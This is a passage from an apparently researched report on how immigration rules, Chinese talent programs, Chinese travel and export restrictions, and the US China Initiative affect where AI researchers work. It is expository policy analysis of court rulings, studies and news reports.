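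The fee is small for the richest AI companies. Anthropic spends slightly more than that on its average employee every month. A university hiring a postdoctoral researcher from abroad would have had to pay more than the researcher's annual salary, and the proclamation gave universities no general exemption. The fee therefore discouraged hiring much more at universities, which train future researchers, than at the leading laboratories, where it had little effect.

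Courts have disagreed about whether the president could impose it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the Association of American Universities sued in Washington and lost on December 23, 2025. According to Fragomen, the judge relied on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners whose arrival would harm American interests. Both groups appealed.

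Twenty states won a challenge in Massachusetts to the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the fee was a tax, which the president cannot impose without authorization from Congress (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). The ruling lifted the fee for employers nationwide. Four days later, Sorokin suspended the ruling so that the government could ask a higher court to intervene, and the fee briefly returned.

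On July 24, the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused to keep the fee in place during the appeal. Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* (2026) explains that the government had not shown it was likely to win, because the immigration statute does not clearly allow such a charge. The court has not yet decided the appeal itself.

Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation on September 18, 2026, for another year. On September 30, Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked the agencies from enforcing either the original policy or the extension. His reason, narrower than Sorokin's, was that the agencies had skipped the public notice and comment that federal law requires before a new rule. IANS reports that Gilliam found the challengers likely to succeed, while Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that he vacated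 the policies, which would go further.

USCIS was not collecting the fee as of November 2026, according to Envoy Global. To resume collecting it, the government would have to overcome both the Massachusetts and California orders. Brown Immigration Law expects the First Circuit appeal to continue into 2027, and the Supreme Court may make the final decision.

A second fee could apply to the student in California. On August 25, 2026, DHS proposed a charge of $103,265 on every H-1B petition subject to the cap. It would cover people already in the United States who change their status, according to BAL's *DHS to propose $103,265 fee for cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026), so companies that hire foreign students straight from American universities would have to pay it. Universities and nonprofit research organizations would not, as USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* notes. The first fee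 had almost the opposite effect, because most students already in the country were exempt but a university could have to pay for a researcher from abroad.

DHS's proposed rule, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), presents the charge as a way to recover part of the cost of running the immigration system. The charge would raise about $8.8 billion a year if employers still filled all 85,000 places, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects that they won't. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions*, the institute also argues that the law lets USCIS recover the cost of handling immigration cases, but not the cost of the wider list of activities in the proposal. DHS is following the notice-and-comment procedure this time, so a legal challenge would probably focus on what Congress has authorized.

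Proclamation 10043 relies on section 212(f), the same provision used for the first H-1B fee. The Massachusetts ruling probably does not endanger the proclamation, because barring someone from entry is closer to what that section describes than demanding money from an employer. A president therefore seems to have a stronger legal basis for keeping out Chinese researchers on security grounds than for making all foreign workers expensive to hire.

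### Waiting for a green card

An H-1B normally lasts for up to six years. To stay permanently, a researcher needs a green card, and the law allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children. People born in any one country can generally receive no more than 7% of these, or about 9,800, unless applicants from other countries leave some unused. The limit is the same for China as for Iceland. It depends on place of birth, so becoming a Canadian citizen would not move a researcher born in China into a shorter queue.

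Strong researchers can apply in the category for extraordinary ability or the one for outstanding professors and researchers, which share a queue. Others apply in a category for people with advanced degrees. Some of these applicants need an employer to show first that it can't find a suitable American, which alone can take more than a year, while others can request a waiver because their work is in the national interest. An approved petition gives the applicant a place in the queue, and each month the State Department announces how far the queue has moved.

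By late 2025, the US green card queue had reached Chinese-born people who had joined the top category around the end of 2022, a wait of about three years. In the advanced-degree category, it had reached those who had joined in spring 2021, a wait of about four and a half years. The Indians it had reached in that category had been waiting since 2013. People from most other countries had no queue in the top category.

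A researcher waiting for permanent residency can usually keep extending her H-1B, so the queue seldom forces anyone out directly, but it makes her more dependent on her employer. If she loses her job, she typically has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave, and founding a company is riskier for her than for a permanent resident. Kahn and MacGarvie, in *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs* (2020), found that the share of Chinese doctoral graduates who stayed fell by 2.4 percentage points for each year of delay. If that held at every length of wait, the United States would lose about ten of every 100 of these graduates with a four-year wait.

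### Where the jobs and the students go

An employer that can't bring a worker to the United States may hire that person abroad. The economist Britta Glennon tested this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). Glennon matched H-1B application records with government data on American multinationals' foreign operations, and compared companies that depended heavily on the visa with companies that did not.

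The comparison used two sudden changes. The H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year, which hurt heavy users of the visa more than other companies. In the lotteries for the 2008 and 2009 fiscal years, chance decided which applications succeeded. After both changes, the affected companies expanded their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. They hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies hired about 0.9.

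If the United States refused 100 such workers, multinationals would add roughly 40 jobs abroad, and the most international ones would add 90. Many of the other workers would find jobs with other employers in their own countries. The restriction moves work out of the United States without creating an equal number of jobs for Americans. Some of that work goes to China, the opposite of what a government worried about Chinese technology would want.

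H-1B visas do not always add much to a company's patents or workforce. Doran, Gelber and Isen, in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), compared companies that won and lost H-1B lotteries in 2005 and 2006. They found no significant increase in patents among the winners, and signs that the new workers partly replaced other employees. The lotteries covered only the last applications to arrive before the cap closed, many from small companies, so the results may not apply to the best researchers at the largest laboratories.

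Neither study covered AI researchers, and there are reasons to expect different results for them. A laboratory that trains one very large model may want its central team in the same building, which would make offshoring harder than it is for routine software. It also has more money for lawyers and foreign offices, and a stronger reason to keep a particular person. Treating the 0.4 figure as a forecast for this group would therefore be misleading.

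Students also change their destinations. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues compared students with Chinese names to other students, before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay afterward. In both cases, more went to other English-speaking countries. The study measures the effect of the whole political climate rather than any one visa rule, and the period it covers ends before Proclamation 10043.

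### What other countries offer

Britain's Global Talent visa removes several obstacles the student would face in California. She would need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, or a qualifying fellowship or research post, but no employer would have to sponsor her, and the visa has no annual cap or per-country quota. Most researchers on it can apply to settle after three years. A five-year visa costs about £6,000 upfront, mostly because of a compulsory health charge.

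Britain also screens for security. Chinese citizens must get a certificate under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before doing postgraduate work in many scientific and technical subjects. The government uses the scheme to check whether their research could help foreign weapons programs. A student whom Proclamation 10043 kept out of the United States could also be refused a certificate, although British officials consider her proposed research as well as where she studied.

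Canada competes for people who have already trained in the United States. In July 2023, it offered open work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders there and received enough applications to fill the places within two days. The applications don't show how many people moved, since some applicants probably wanted the permit only as insurance. Canada's budget of late 2025 promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. Its main system for permanent residence awards points for education, age, language and work experience, and does not limit places by country of birth. A Chinese researcher with a doctorate could settle there in less time than she would wait for an American green card.

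The European Union has no single immigration system. Its Blue Card is a work permit for graduates with a job that pays enough, but national governments issue the cards and set the exact salary threshold. Germany issues most of them. Separate EU rules let foreign researchers and students stay for at least nine months after finishing their work or degree to look for a job or start a company. In May 2025, the European Commission announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers from abroad. Since October 2025, China has offered the K visa to young science and technology graduates.

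These countries have made visas easier to get, but they still lack American salaries and computing power. In the 2019 conference count, Europe employed fewer leading researchers than it had educated. Visa rules probably matter most when two job offers are otherwise similar, and American companies now make such offers possible by opening laboratories abroad. A researcher who joins OpenAI in London works for an American company, but she pays British taxes, can settle in Britain and may later start a company there.

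## How does China recruit researchers abroad and keep its own at home?

In the 2000s, the Chinese government had trouble persuading its best scientists to come home. The Communist Party's leadership responded in December 2008 with the Thousand Talents Plan. Government talent programs like this one offer researchers abroad money, posts or laboratories to move to China or work part-time for its institutions. The party hoped to attract about 2,000 leading researchers and entrepreneurs within five to ten years. By 2017 the plan had recruited more than 7,000 people, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2019). China has launched more than 200 talent programs, according to *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy.

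### How a talent program works

Under Thousand Talents, a university in Hangzhou that wanted to hire a machine-learning professor working in California, for example, would find her, often through former students or a professional association, agree on terms and nominate her. A ministry checked the application and a panel of experts reviewed it. An office under the party's Central Organization Department, which also manages senior officials' careers, made the final decision. The professor's contract was with the university, which provided her salary and laboratory. The central government paid a bonus, and the city often added money for housing.

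The program had several tracks, which asked for very different amounts of time in China. These were the main terms for researchers in the early 2010s:

| Track | Who could apply | Time in China | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Senior researchers under 55 | At least nine months a year for three years | 1 million yuan (about $150,000) |
| Short-term | Senior researchers under 55 | At least two months a year for three years | 500,000 yuan |
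| Youth | Researchers under 40 with experience abroad | Full time | 500,000 yuan, plus 1 to 3 million for research |

The short-term track existed because many senior scientists would not give up a post abroad. *Can China Bring Back the Best?* (Zweig and Wang, 2013) found that the very best overseas Chinese scientists had mostly not returned full time, despite the party's efforts. A part-time contract let a Chinese university use their names, advice and contacts for a couple of months a year.

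The bonuses are now small compared with what companies pay the most sought-after AI researchers. ByteDance's best offers to new graduates exceed 6 million yuan a year, several times the one-time bonus the long-term track paid a senior professor. A state program probably matters more to people who want an academic career, because it can provide a laboratory, students and research money.

### Which contract terms cause legal trouble

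Most terms in these contracts are ordinary. Universities everywhere pay moving costs, equip laboratories and set publication targets, and a government may subsidize them. A professor who resigns from a job in California, moves to Hangzhou and leaves her files behind has usually broken no American law.

A part-time post is riskier. Her American university pays her for full-time work and will normally require her to report outside jobs. If she also has a federal research grant, she must tell the funding agency about other research support and appointments. Taking the second job may be lawful, but lying about it on a grant application can be a crime. The Senate report found that some contracts encouraged such lying by forbidding participants to disclose the terms.

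Other clauses concern the research itself. A contract may give the Chinese university the rights to whatever the professor invents during its term, including inventions that already belong to her employer in California. It may instead require her to reproduce her American laboratory's work in China, so that both governments fund the same project without the American one knowing. The most serious clauses require a recruit to bring specific technology. Doing so could be trade secret theft or a breach of export controls, even if the recruit never moves.

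Part-time appointments in China take less talent from the United States than permanent moves do, but they cause more legal trouble. A professor who moves to Hangzhou takes her skills with her but has only one employer. If she stays in California and spends her summers in Hangzhou, she continues to teach American students, but her duties to the two institutions may conflict. American law now bars people in recruitment programs with the more troubling terms from federal research funding.

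Thousands of people have joined or applied to Chinese talent programs, so doing so is weak evidence that someone has stolen anything. It can still help explain a motive. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, had applied to one in Shanghai.

### From Thousand Talents to Qiming

Chinese officials advertised the Thousand Talents program for a decade, and universities published the names of people who won places. This changed in 2018, as American investigators began to treat participation as a warning sign. *China hushes up scheme to recruit overseas scientists* (2018), a report in Nature, described a notice circulating online that told Chinese institutions to omit the program's name from written invitations and to contact candidates by phone or fax rather than email. Lists of participants disappeared from official websites.

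Reuters reported in *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023) that a program called Qiming had replaced the Thousand Talents Plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees Qiming, which recruits in fields that include sensitive ones such as semiconductors. Recruits could receive signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Reuters relied on three unnamed people and on national and local government documents, so the program's existence is fairly certain. Its size is much less certain because the government does not publish the names of those it selects.

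The youth branch has a more open successor, an overseas version of the Excellent Young Scientists Fund. China's main science funding agency, the National Natural Science Foundation, invites applications each year. Applicants must generally be under 40, and winners must give up their jobs abroad and work full-time in China for at least three years. This avoids the problem of researchers working for a foreign and a Chinese employer at the same time.

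Secrecy protects participants from foreign investigators, but if they are found out, an unreported post in a hidden program looks more suspicious than one on a public list. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring whether the money achieves anything. The one good evaluation of a Chinese talent program was possible only because the government used to publish participants' names.

### What the youth program achieved

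Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China’s Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, published in the journal Science, asked whom the youth branch attracted and what happened to their research. The study covers the first four groups, from 2011 to 2013, and compares 399 scientists who accepted a place with 73 who declined one. SCCEI gives the main differences before anyone moved:

| | Accepted | Declined |
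|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Scientists who accepted the program's offers ranked in the top 15% for publications among young, research-active scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, and those who declined ranked in the top 10%. The two groups differed most in their jobs. Nearly everyone who declined already had a faculty post, while most of those who accepted were working in someone else's laboratory. Those who declined therefore had much less to gain from the program.

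Shi and colleagues measured the effect of returning by matching each returnee with a scientist who had a similar education and early publication record but had stayed at a university abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27% more than their matches, and they also published more in leading journals. They published slightly fewer papers as first author, usually the person who did most of the work, but 144% more as last author, usually the head of the laboratory. Returning seems mainly to have let people run their own laboratories several years earlier than they would have abroad.

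Funding and team size explain much of the returnees' advantage. With both held equal, the returnees published 1.4 times as many last-author papers as their matches instead of 2.4 times, so the two factors account for about 70% of the extra papers. The returnees did especially well in chemistry and the life sciences, where research depends on equipment and large teams. In Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), Yanbo Wang, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers would have to work out which tools help to recruit and keep researchers. The results suggest that giving researchers their own laboratories is one such tool. An American agency could do the same for young scientists, and SCCEI notes that they receive a declining share of American research grants.

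The study's matching can account for education and past papers but not for ambition, and people who expected to do well in China were probably more likely to go. The comparison also leaves out anyone who joined a company. That matters little in chemistry but a great deal in AI, where many of the best researchers work in industry and papers are a poor measure of what someone knows about training a large model. The most recent scientists in the study were selected in 2013, before China had any leading AI laboratories, so its results may not apply to the people Qiming recruits today.

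Nearly all participants in China's Young Thousand Talents program had Chinese backgrounds, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. The program brought back some Chinese emigrants, but it did not show that China could attract many researchers from elsewhere.

### The K visa

The government tried to reach a wider group with the K visa, which became available on October 1, 2025. It is for young foreigners who have a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from a well-known university, or who teach or do research at one. Applicants do not need an invitation from an employer or other host in China, which is the main difference from earlier visas. Holders may enter China several times, take part in research exchanges, start companies and do business.

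The K visa began less than two weeks after President Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B fee, and The New York Times' *As Trump’s H-1B Visa Fee Targets Foreign Workers, China Woos Them* (2025) contrasted the two. The timing was partly a coincidence, because Beijing had announced the visa in August, before the fee. An H-1B comes with a job and often a path to permanent residence, but it was unclear from the published rules whether K visa holders could take ordinary employment.

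Many Chinese people objected even to this visa. Almost 19% of 16-to-24-year-olds who were not students were unemployed in August 2025, and graduates asked why the government was inviting foreigners to compete with them. The online backlash forced the government to respond, according to The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks* (2025), and state media explained that the visa was not an immigration program. Domestic politics therefore limits how far Beijing can go in recruiting foreigners, much as it limits Washington. Even an offer to a few thousand AI researchers is hard to separate from the wider public argument about jobs.

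### What the 30-to-1 ratio measures

A year later, the results looked modest. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Zeyi Yang, reports that China introduced a visa for scientists and offered large grants while the Trump administration made foreign researchers harder to hire. According to the summary above the article, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person in China "made the opposite journey".

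The ratio comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's count of NeurIPS authors. It is the number with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States, divided by the number with an American first degree who work in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the "one" in the ratio as a researcher who moved from the United States to China in return, which makes it sound like a count of moves. Carnegie itself calls the ratio a "balance of talent flows", but defines it by where people studied and where they work now, so someone who left Shanghai in 1998 counts the same as someone who left in 2024.

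The ratio leaves out researchers who earned their first degree in China, went abroad and then returned. This excludes Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot after a doctorate in Pittsburgh, and nearly everyone in the group that Thousand Talents mainly recruited. The ratio also leaves out a French or Indian researcher who moves to Beijing, but a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston and then came home counts as an American in China.

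Part of the gap exists because far more of the authors studied in China. In 2025, 57% of the authors had a Chinese first degree and 13% had an American one, so more than four times as many could have moved from China to the United States as in the other direction. Adjusting for this makes the imbalance much smaller than 30 to one, but an author educated in China was still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an author educated in the United States was to work in China.

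The smaller side of the ratio also represents very few people. The count covers a little over 10,000 authors, and about 31% of those with Chinese first degrees work outside China. Even if that entire 31% worked in the United States, the smaller side would include only about 60 authors, and ten more would lower the ratio from 30 to about 26. The 2022 count used a much smaller sample, so the fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence that China has become more attractive to Americans.

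Damien Ma, who led the study, noted that Chinese-origin researchers had become more prominent in the United States despite political tensions. Their share of the AI researchers working there rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. China is also keeping more of its graduates, and a smaller share of everyone educated there works in the United States. The two trends are compatible because the first is measured as a share of AI researchers in the United States, not of people educated in China.

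The claim that China struggles to attract foreigners is well supported, mostly by another result from the same data. Only about one in 25 authors who work in China earned their first degree elsewhere. These data cannot show whether the K visa has failed, because authors had to submit their papers in May 2025, months before the visa existed. Experts cited by IANS make the same point about American policy, saying that many of these researchers decided where to live years before the recent visa restrictions and funding cuts.

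News reports about individual moves don't show how often China succeeds in recruiting AI researchers. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists people who moved in the first half of the year, including a Nobel Prize winner, but it covers all of science. Ling Haibin, who studies how computers interpret images, is one of the few people on the list whose work is close to AI. Nobody publishes a list of scientists who turned down offers to move to China.

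### Recruitment by companies

Chinese companies now do much of the recruiting without any government program. KrASIA reported that they used booths at NeurIPS 2025 to look for researchers willing to return to China. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI that year and made him its chief AI scientist. He had studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Princeton. Such hiring is generally legal in the United States as long as the recruit takes no secrets.

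In Taiwan, a company from mainland China needs official permission to do business, including hiring, and recruiting without it can be a crime. Prosecutors can therefore charge the people who run an unapproved recruiting office without proving that anyone copied files. This is an unusually direct attempt to stop the movement of tacit knowledge, which trade secret law mostly does not restrict.

The best-known AI case began in March 2021, when prosecutors in New Taipei raided two companies. They alleged that Bitmain, a Beijing chip designer, had set up the companies to hire hundreds of Taiwanese engineers for AI projects. Four years later, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies. It accused one of them, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of using a firm registered in Samoa as cover. The bureau had investigated over a hundred such cases since late 2020. In January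 2026, prosecutors charged two Taiwanese citizens and issued a warrant for Pete Lau, the chief executive of the phone maker OnePlus, over the hiring of more than 70 engineers.

These cases mostly concern chips, phones and software, and an allegation of hiring does not show how much know-how reached China. The law also does not stop an engineer from moving to Shanghai for a job. Taiwan restricts such moves only for certain people, such as those who have worked on sensitive technology with government funding. A mainland company may therefore still recruit engineers with large salaries after its Taipei office has closed.

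### Who may leave China

China has also begun to restrict the travel of its own AI researchers. The government has published some of these measures, while others are known only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously:

| Date | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds some employees' passports | Unnamed sources |
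| March 2026 | Officials tell two founders of Manus not to leave China | Unnamed sources |
| April 2026 | China blocks Meta's purchase of Manus | Official |
| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private companies need approval to travel | Unnamed sources |
| September 15, 2026 | New exit rules take effect | Official |
| September 28, 2026 | Some relatives of AI and chip executives need approval too | Unnamed sources |
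| October 16, 2026 | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | Official, not final |

*China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions* cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities had been advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done with Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei finance chief whom Canada arrested at American request in 2018.

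Holding a researcher's passport is a stronger restriction than official advice not to travel, though such advice may be hard to refuse. In the same month, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of some research staff. Chinese government offices and state companies have long held the passports of employees in sensitive posts. Noqta (2026) also mentions AI staff surrendering passports in 2026, but it gives no source, and better sources on the 2026 restrictions describe a system of approvals instead.

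China's travel restrictions on AI researchers at private companies became public on May 26, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to go abroad if the government considered them strategically important. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) adds that officials place people on a list according to their value to the country. Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and managers of state companies for years, but applying such restrictions to employees of private firms was new.

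Another Bloomberg report said that in September officials told several specialists that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site, and InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian one, both summarize the report. The rule affects the families of some executives at AI and chip companies whose work the government considers critical to national security. It may be meant to keep families at home when a specialist travels, which gives the specialist a strong reason to return. Two of Bloomberg's sources knew directly of specialists who had received such instructions, and others said the government planned to add more people to the list.

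The travel restrictions probably exist. Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, each with separate sources, described similar measures over 18 months, and these resemble the measures China already applies to state employees. Dozens of outlets covered the May restrictions, but nearly all of them repeat one Bloomberg report, so they add little evidence. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse a request, so it is unclear how much the restrictions limit travel.

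### The Manus case

The Manus case shows how a government can use a travel ban in a business dispute. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little supervision. The company started in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion and that the start-up would end its operations in China. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese authorities said they would review the sale because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

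In March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that officials questioned the two about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. They could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said the deal complied fully with the law.

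China formally blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus in April. Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, called this a rare reversal of a high-profile cross-border deal. The founders were back in control by September, but the ownership remained unsettled and Tencent was a possible main shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

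Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people in many industries from leaving the country while it considers investigating them, so the ban on the founders is weak evidence of a policy on AI. The order to cancel the sale is stronger evidence, because it prevented an American company from acquiring the team, the product and the know-how in a single purchase.

Both founders lived in Singapore, and the authorities could hold them only because they came to Beijing for the meeting, which other Chinese founders abroad will have noticed. Moving a company's office to Singapore did not put it beyond the Chinese government's reach, but a founder with no staff or family in China would have had less reason to attend. Bloomberg's September report suggested a similar effect on employees: specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers,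 presumably before they become important enough to need permission.

### The exit rules of September 2026

China's new exit rules give some travel restrictions a public legal basis. Two provisions could affect researchers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report. If a citizen commits crimes abroad that endanger national security, officials can stop them from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. Officials can also impose an exit ban on a citizen who breaks the rules on importing or exporting technology, if the breach endangers industrial or technological security.

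China's 2012 exit law already let the government stop people from leaving if their departure might harm national security. The new rules name technology exports as a separate ground, which gives officials a clearer basis for acting against an engineer. In some cases officials don't have to tell the person about the ban, according to The New Indian Express' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026), so a researcher might learn of it only at the airport.

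China's internet regulator said that the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, and that citizens with legitimate reasons to travel had nothing to fear. Human Rights Watch's *China: New Border Decree Curtails Right to Leave* (2026) objects that the rules give officials more discretion to bar people arbitrarily from leaving the country, in violation of their right to do so. The regulator's assurance carries less weight because officials can decide for themselves that an engineer has broken export rules and impose a ban without a court finding.

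The published rules punish or prevent specific conduct and do not require AI staff to ask permission before a holiday. The reported approval system instead restricts people because of what they know, so an Alibaba engineer who has done nothing wrong might be free to travel under the September rules but still need approval because they are on an unpublished list.

### Do the October export controls apply to people?

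A month later, on October 16, the Ministry of Commerce proposed to expand the list of technologies that companies cannot freely export. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Officials had already discussed new limits and tougher penalties for AI technology theft with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai in July, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

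China's draft AI export controls would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

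The draft lists technologies and does not forbid anyone to travel or work for a foreign company. It could still affect researchers, because Chinese law treats technical services and the transfer of know-how as ways of exporting technology. If the final list includes an unpublished training method used at ByteDance, an engineer who leaves for a laboratory in London may need a license to describe it there, even if she took no files. Published work is exempt, but the most valuable parts of a training recipe are usually unpublished.

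The September exit rules could then apply to her as well. A citizen who exports listed technology without a license breaks the export rules. If she visits China and officials decide that she endangered technological security, they could bar her from leaving. Each technology the ministry adds to the list gives officials another possible reason to stop someone. It is unclear how they would distinguish an engineer's general skill from her former employer's know-how, a distinction American courts have struggled with for decades.

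Some of China's controls apply directly to people. In October 2025, China barred its citizens from helping foreign rare-earth mining and processing projects without permission, then suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with the United States. A similar rule for AI would apply even to Chinese citizens doing research in California who have never worked for a Chinese company.

### Can China recruit and restrict at the same time?

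China's travel restrictions cannot explain why more of its researchers have stayed home, because conference counts show the rise began before Beijing introduced travel approvals at private companies or the new exit rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 69% of Chinese-educated authors work in China, while 89% of American-educated authors stay in the United States and 77% of South Korean-educated authors stay in South Korea. Neither the United States nor South Korea relies on travel approvals for AI staff.

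The restrictions may make recruitment harder. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering an offer from Hangzhou now has to ask whether she and her family could leave again. That may matter less than money to a young scientist who wants her own laboratory. It probably matters most to well-established researchers with families and property abroad, the group that turned down the youth program a decade ago. China could reassure them by publishing who needs approval, for how long and how to appeal, but a public list would also help foreign recruiters identify whom to approach.

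## What did the US China Initiative prosecute, and why did it end?

China tries to keep know-how at home partly by restricting travel. The United States rarely stops its residents from leaving, so it has relied more on criminal law. On November 1, 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage and related conduct linked to China. VOA's *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage* (2018) reported that a grand jury had indicted a Chinese state-owned company and a Taiwanese firm on charges of stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American memory-chip maker.

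In that first case, the Taiwanese firm, UMC, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted the state-owned company, Fujian Jinhua, in 2024. By then the program had ended, and most of the argument about it concerned professors who had not told their funders about work in China.

### What the department set out to do

The Department of Justice listed ten goals in a fact sheet for the launch. The first was to find the most important trade secret thefts and give investigators enough resources to pursue them. Others covered unregistered foreign agents, Chinese investment in American companies, bribery by Chinese firms and the supply chain for 5G phone networks. John Demers, who headed the department's National Security Division, led the program with a senior FBI official, five US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors of their districts) and several other officials.

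The second goal was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning people who gather information for a foreign state without being professional spies. The department's examples were researchers in laboratories, universities and the defense industry who were "being coopted into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests". That wording covers far more than theft. A professor who teaches a published method to students in Wuhan also transfers technology, and an official might well consider that contrary to U.S. interests. The broad category gave prosecutors a reason to look into academic ties with China before they had evidence of theft.

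To justify the program, the Department of Justice (2020) stated that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret theft cases had some link to China. Both figures describe the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they would rise if China stole more, but also if the FBI investigated China more closely.

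### From stolen secrets to grant forms

The program's caseload changed quickly, and the main reason lies in what each charge requires:

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Does it require a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The defendant stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | Yes |
| Trade secret theft | The defendant stole a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would hurt the owner | Yes |
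| Wire fraud | The defendant used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception | No |
| False statement | The defendant knowingly and willfully told a material lie in a federal matter | No |

To win an economic espionage case against the California professor who spends her summers at a university in Hangzhou, prosecutors would have to identify a particular secret, show that its owner protected it, and prove that she took it or tried to, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government. Most university research would not qualify as a secret, because scientists intend to publish it.

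A false statement charge requires much less proof, because prosecutors would not have to show that any knowledge had left California. They would look for a grant form on which she left out the Hangzhou job, a contract showing that she had it, and evidence that she knew the form asked about it. Agents could find the first two in a funding agency's files and on a Chinese university's website.

Undisclosed jobs were a problem because they could hide a conflict of interest or double funding. But before 2018, universities and agencies usually dealt with such omissions themselves, by correcting a form, recovering money or firing someone. Prosecutors now treated them as possible crimes and announced the cases under the same label as spying.

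### How many cases, and how they ended

The fullest count comes from three reporters at the magazine MIT Technology Review, who published a database in December 2021. They built it from the department's announcements, court records and interviews, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. Its main results were:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
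| Individual defendants | 148 |
| Defendants of Chinese heritage | 130 (88%) |
| Defendants who pleaded guilty or lost at trial | 40 (27%) |
| Defendants still facing charges | 95 (64%) |
| Cases about "research integrity", mostly undisclosed ties | 23 |
| Cases with any charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 |
| Cases that charged economic espionage itself | 8 |

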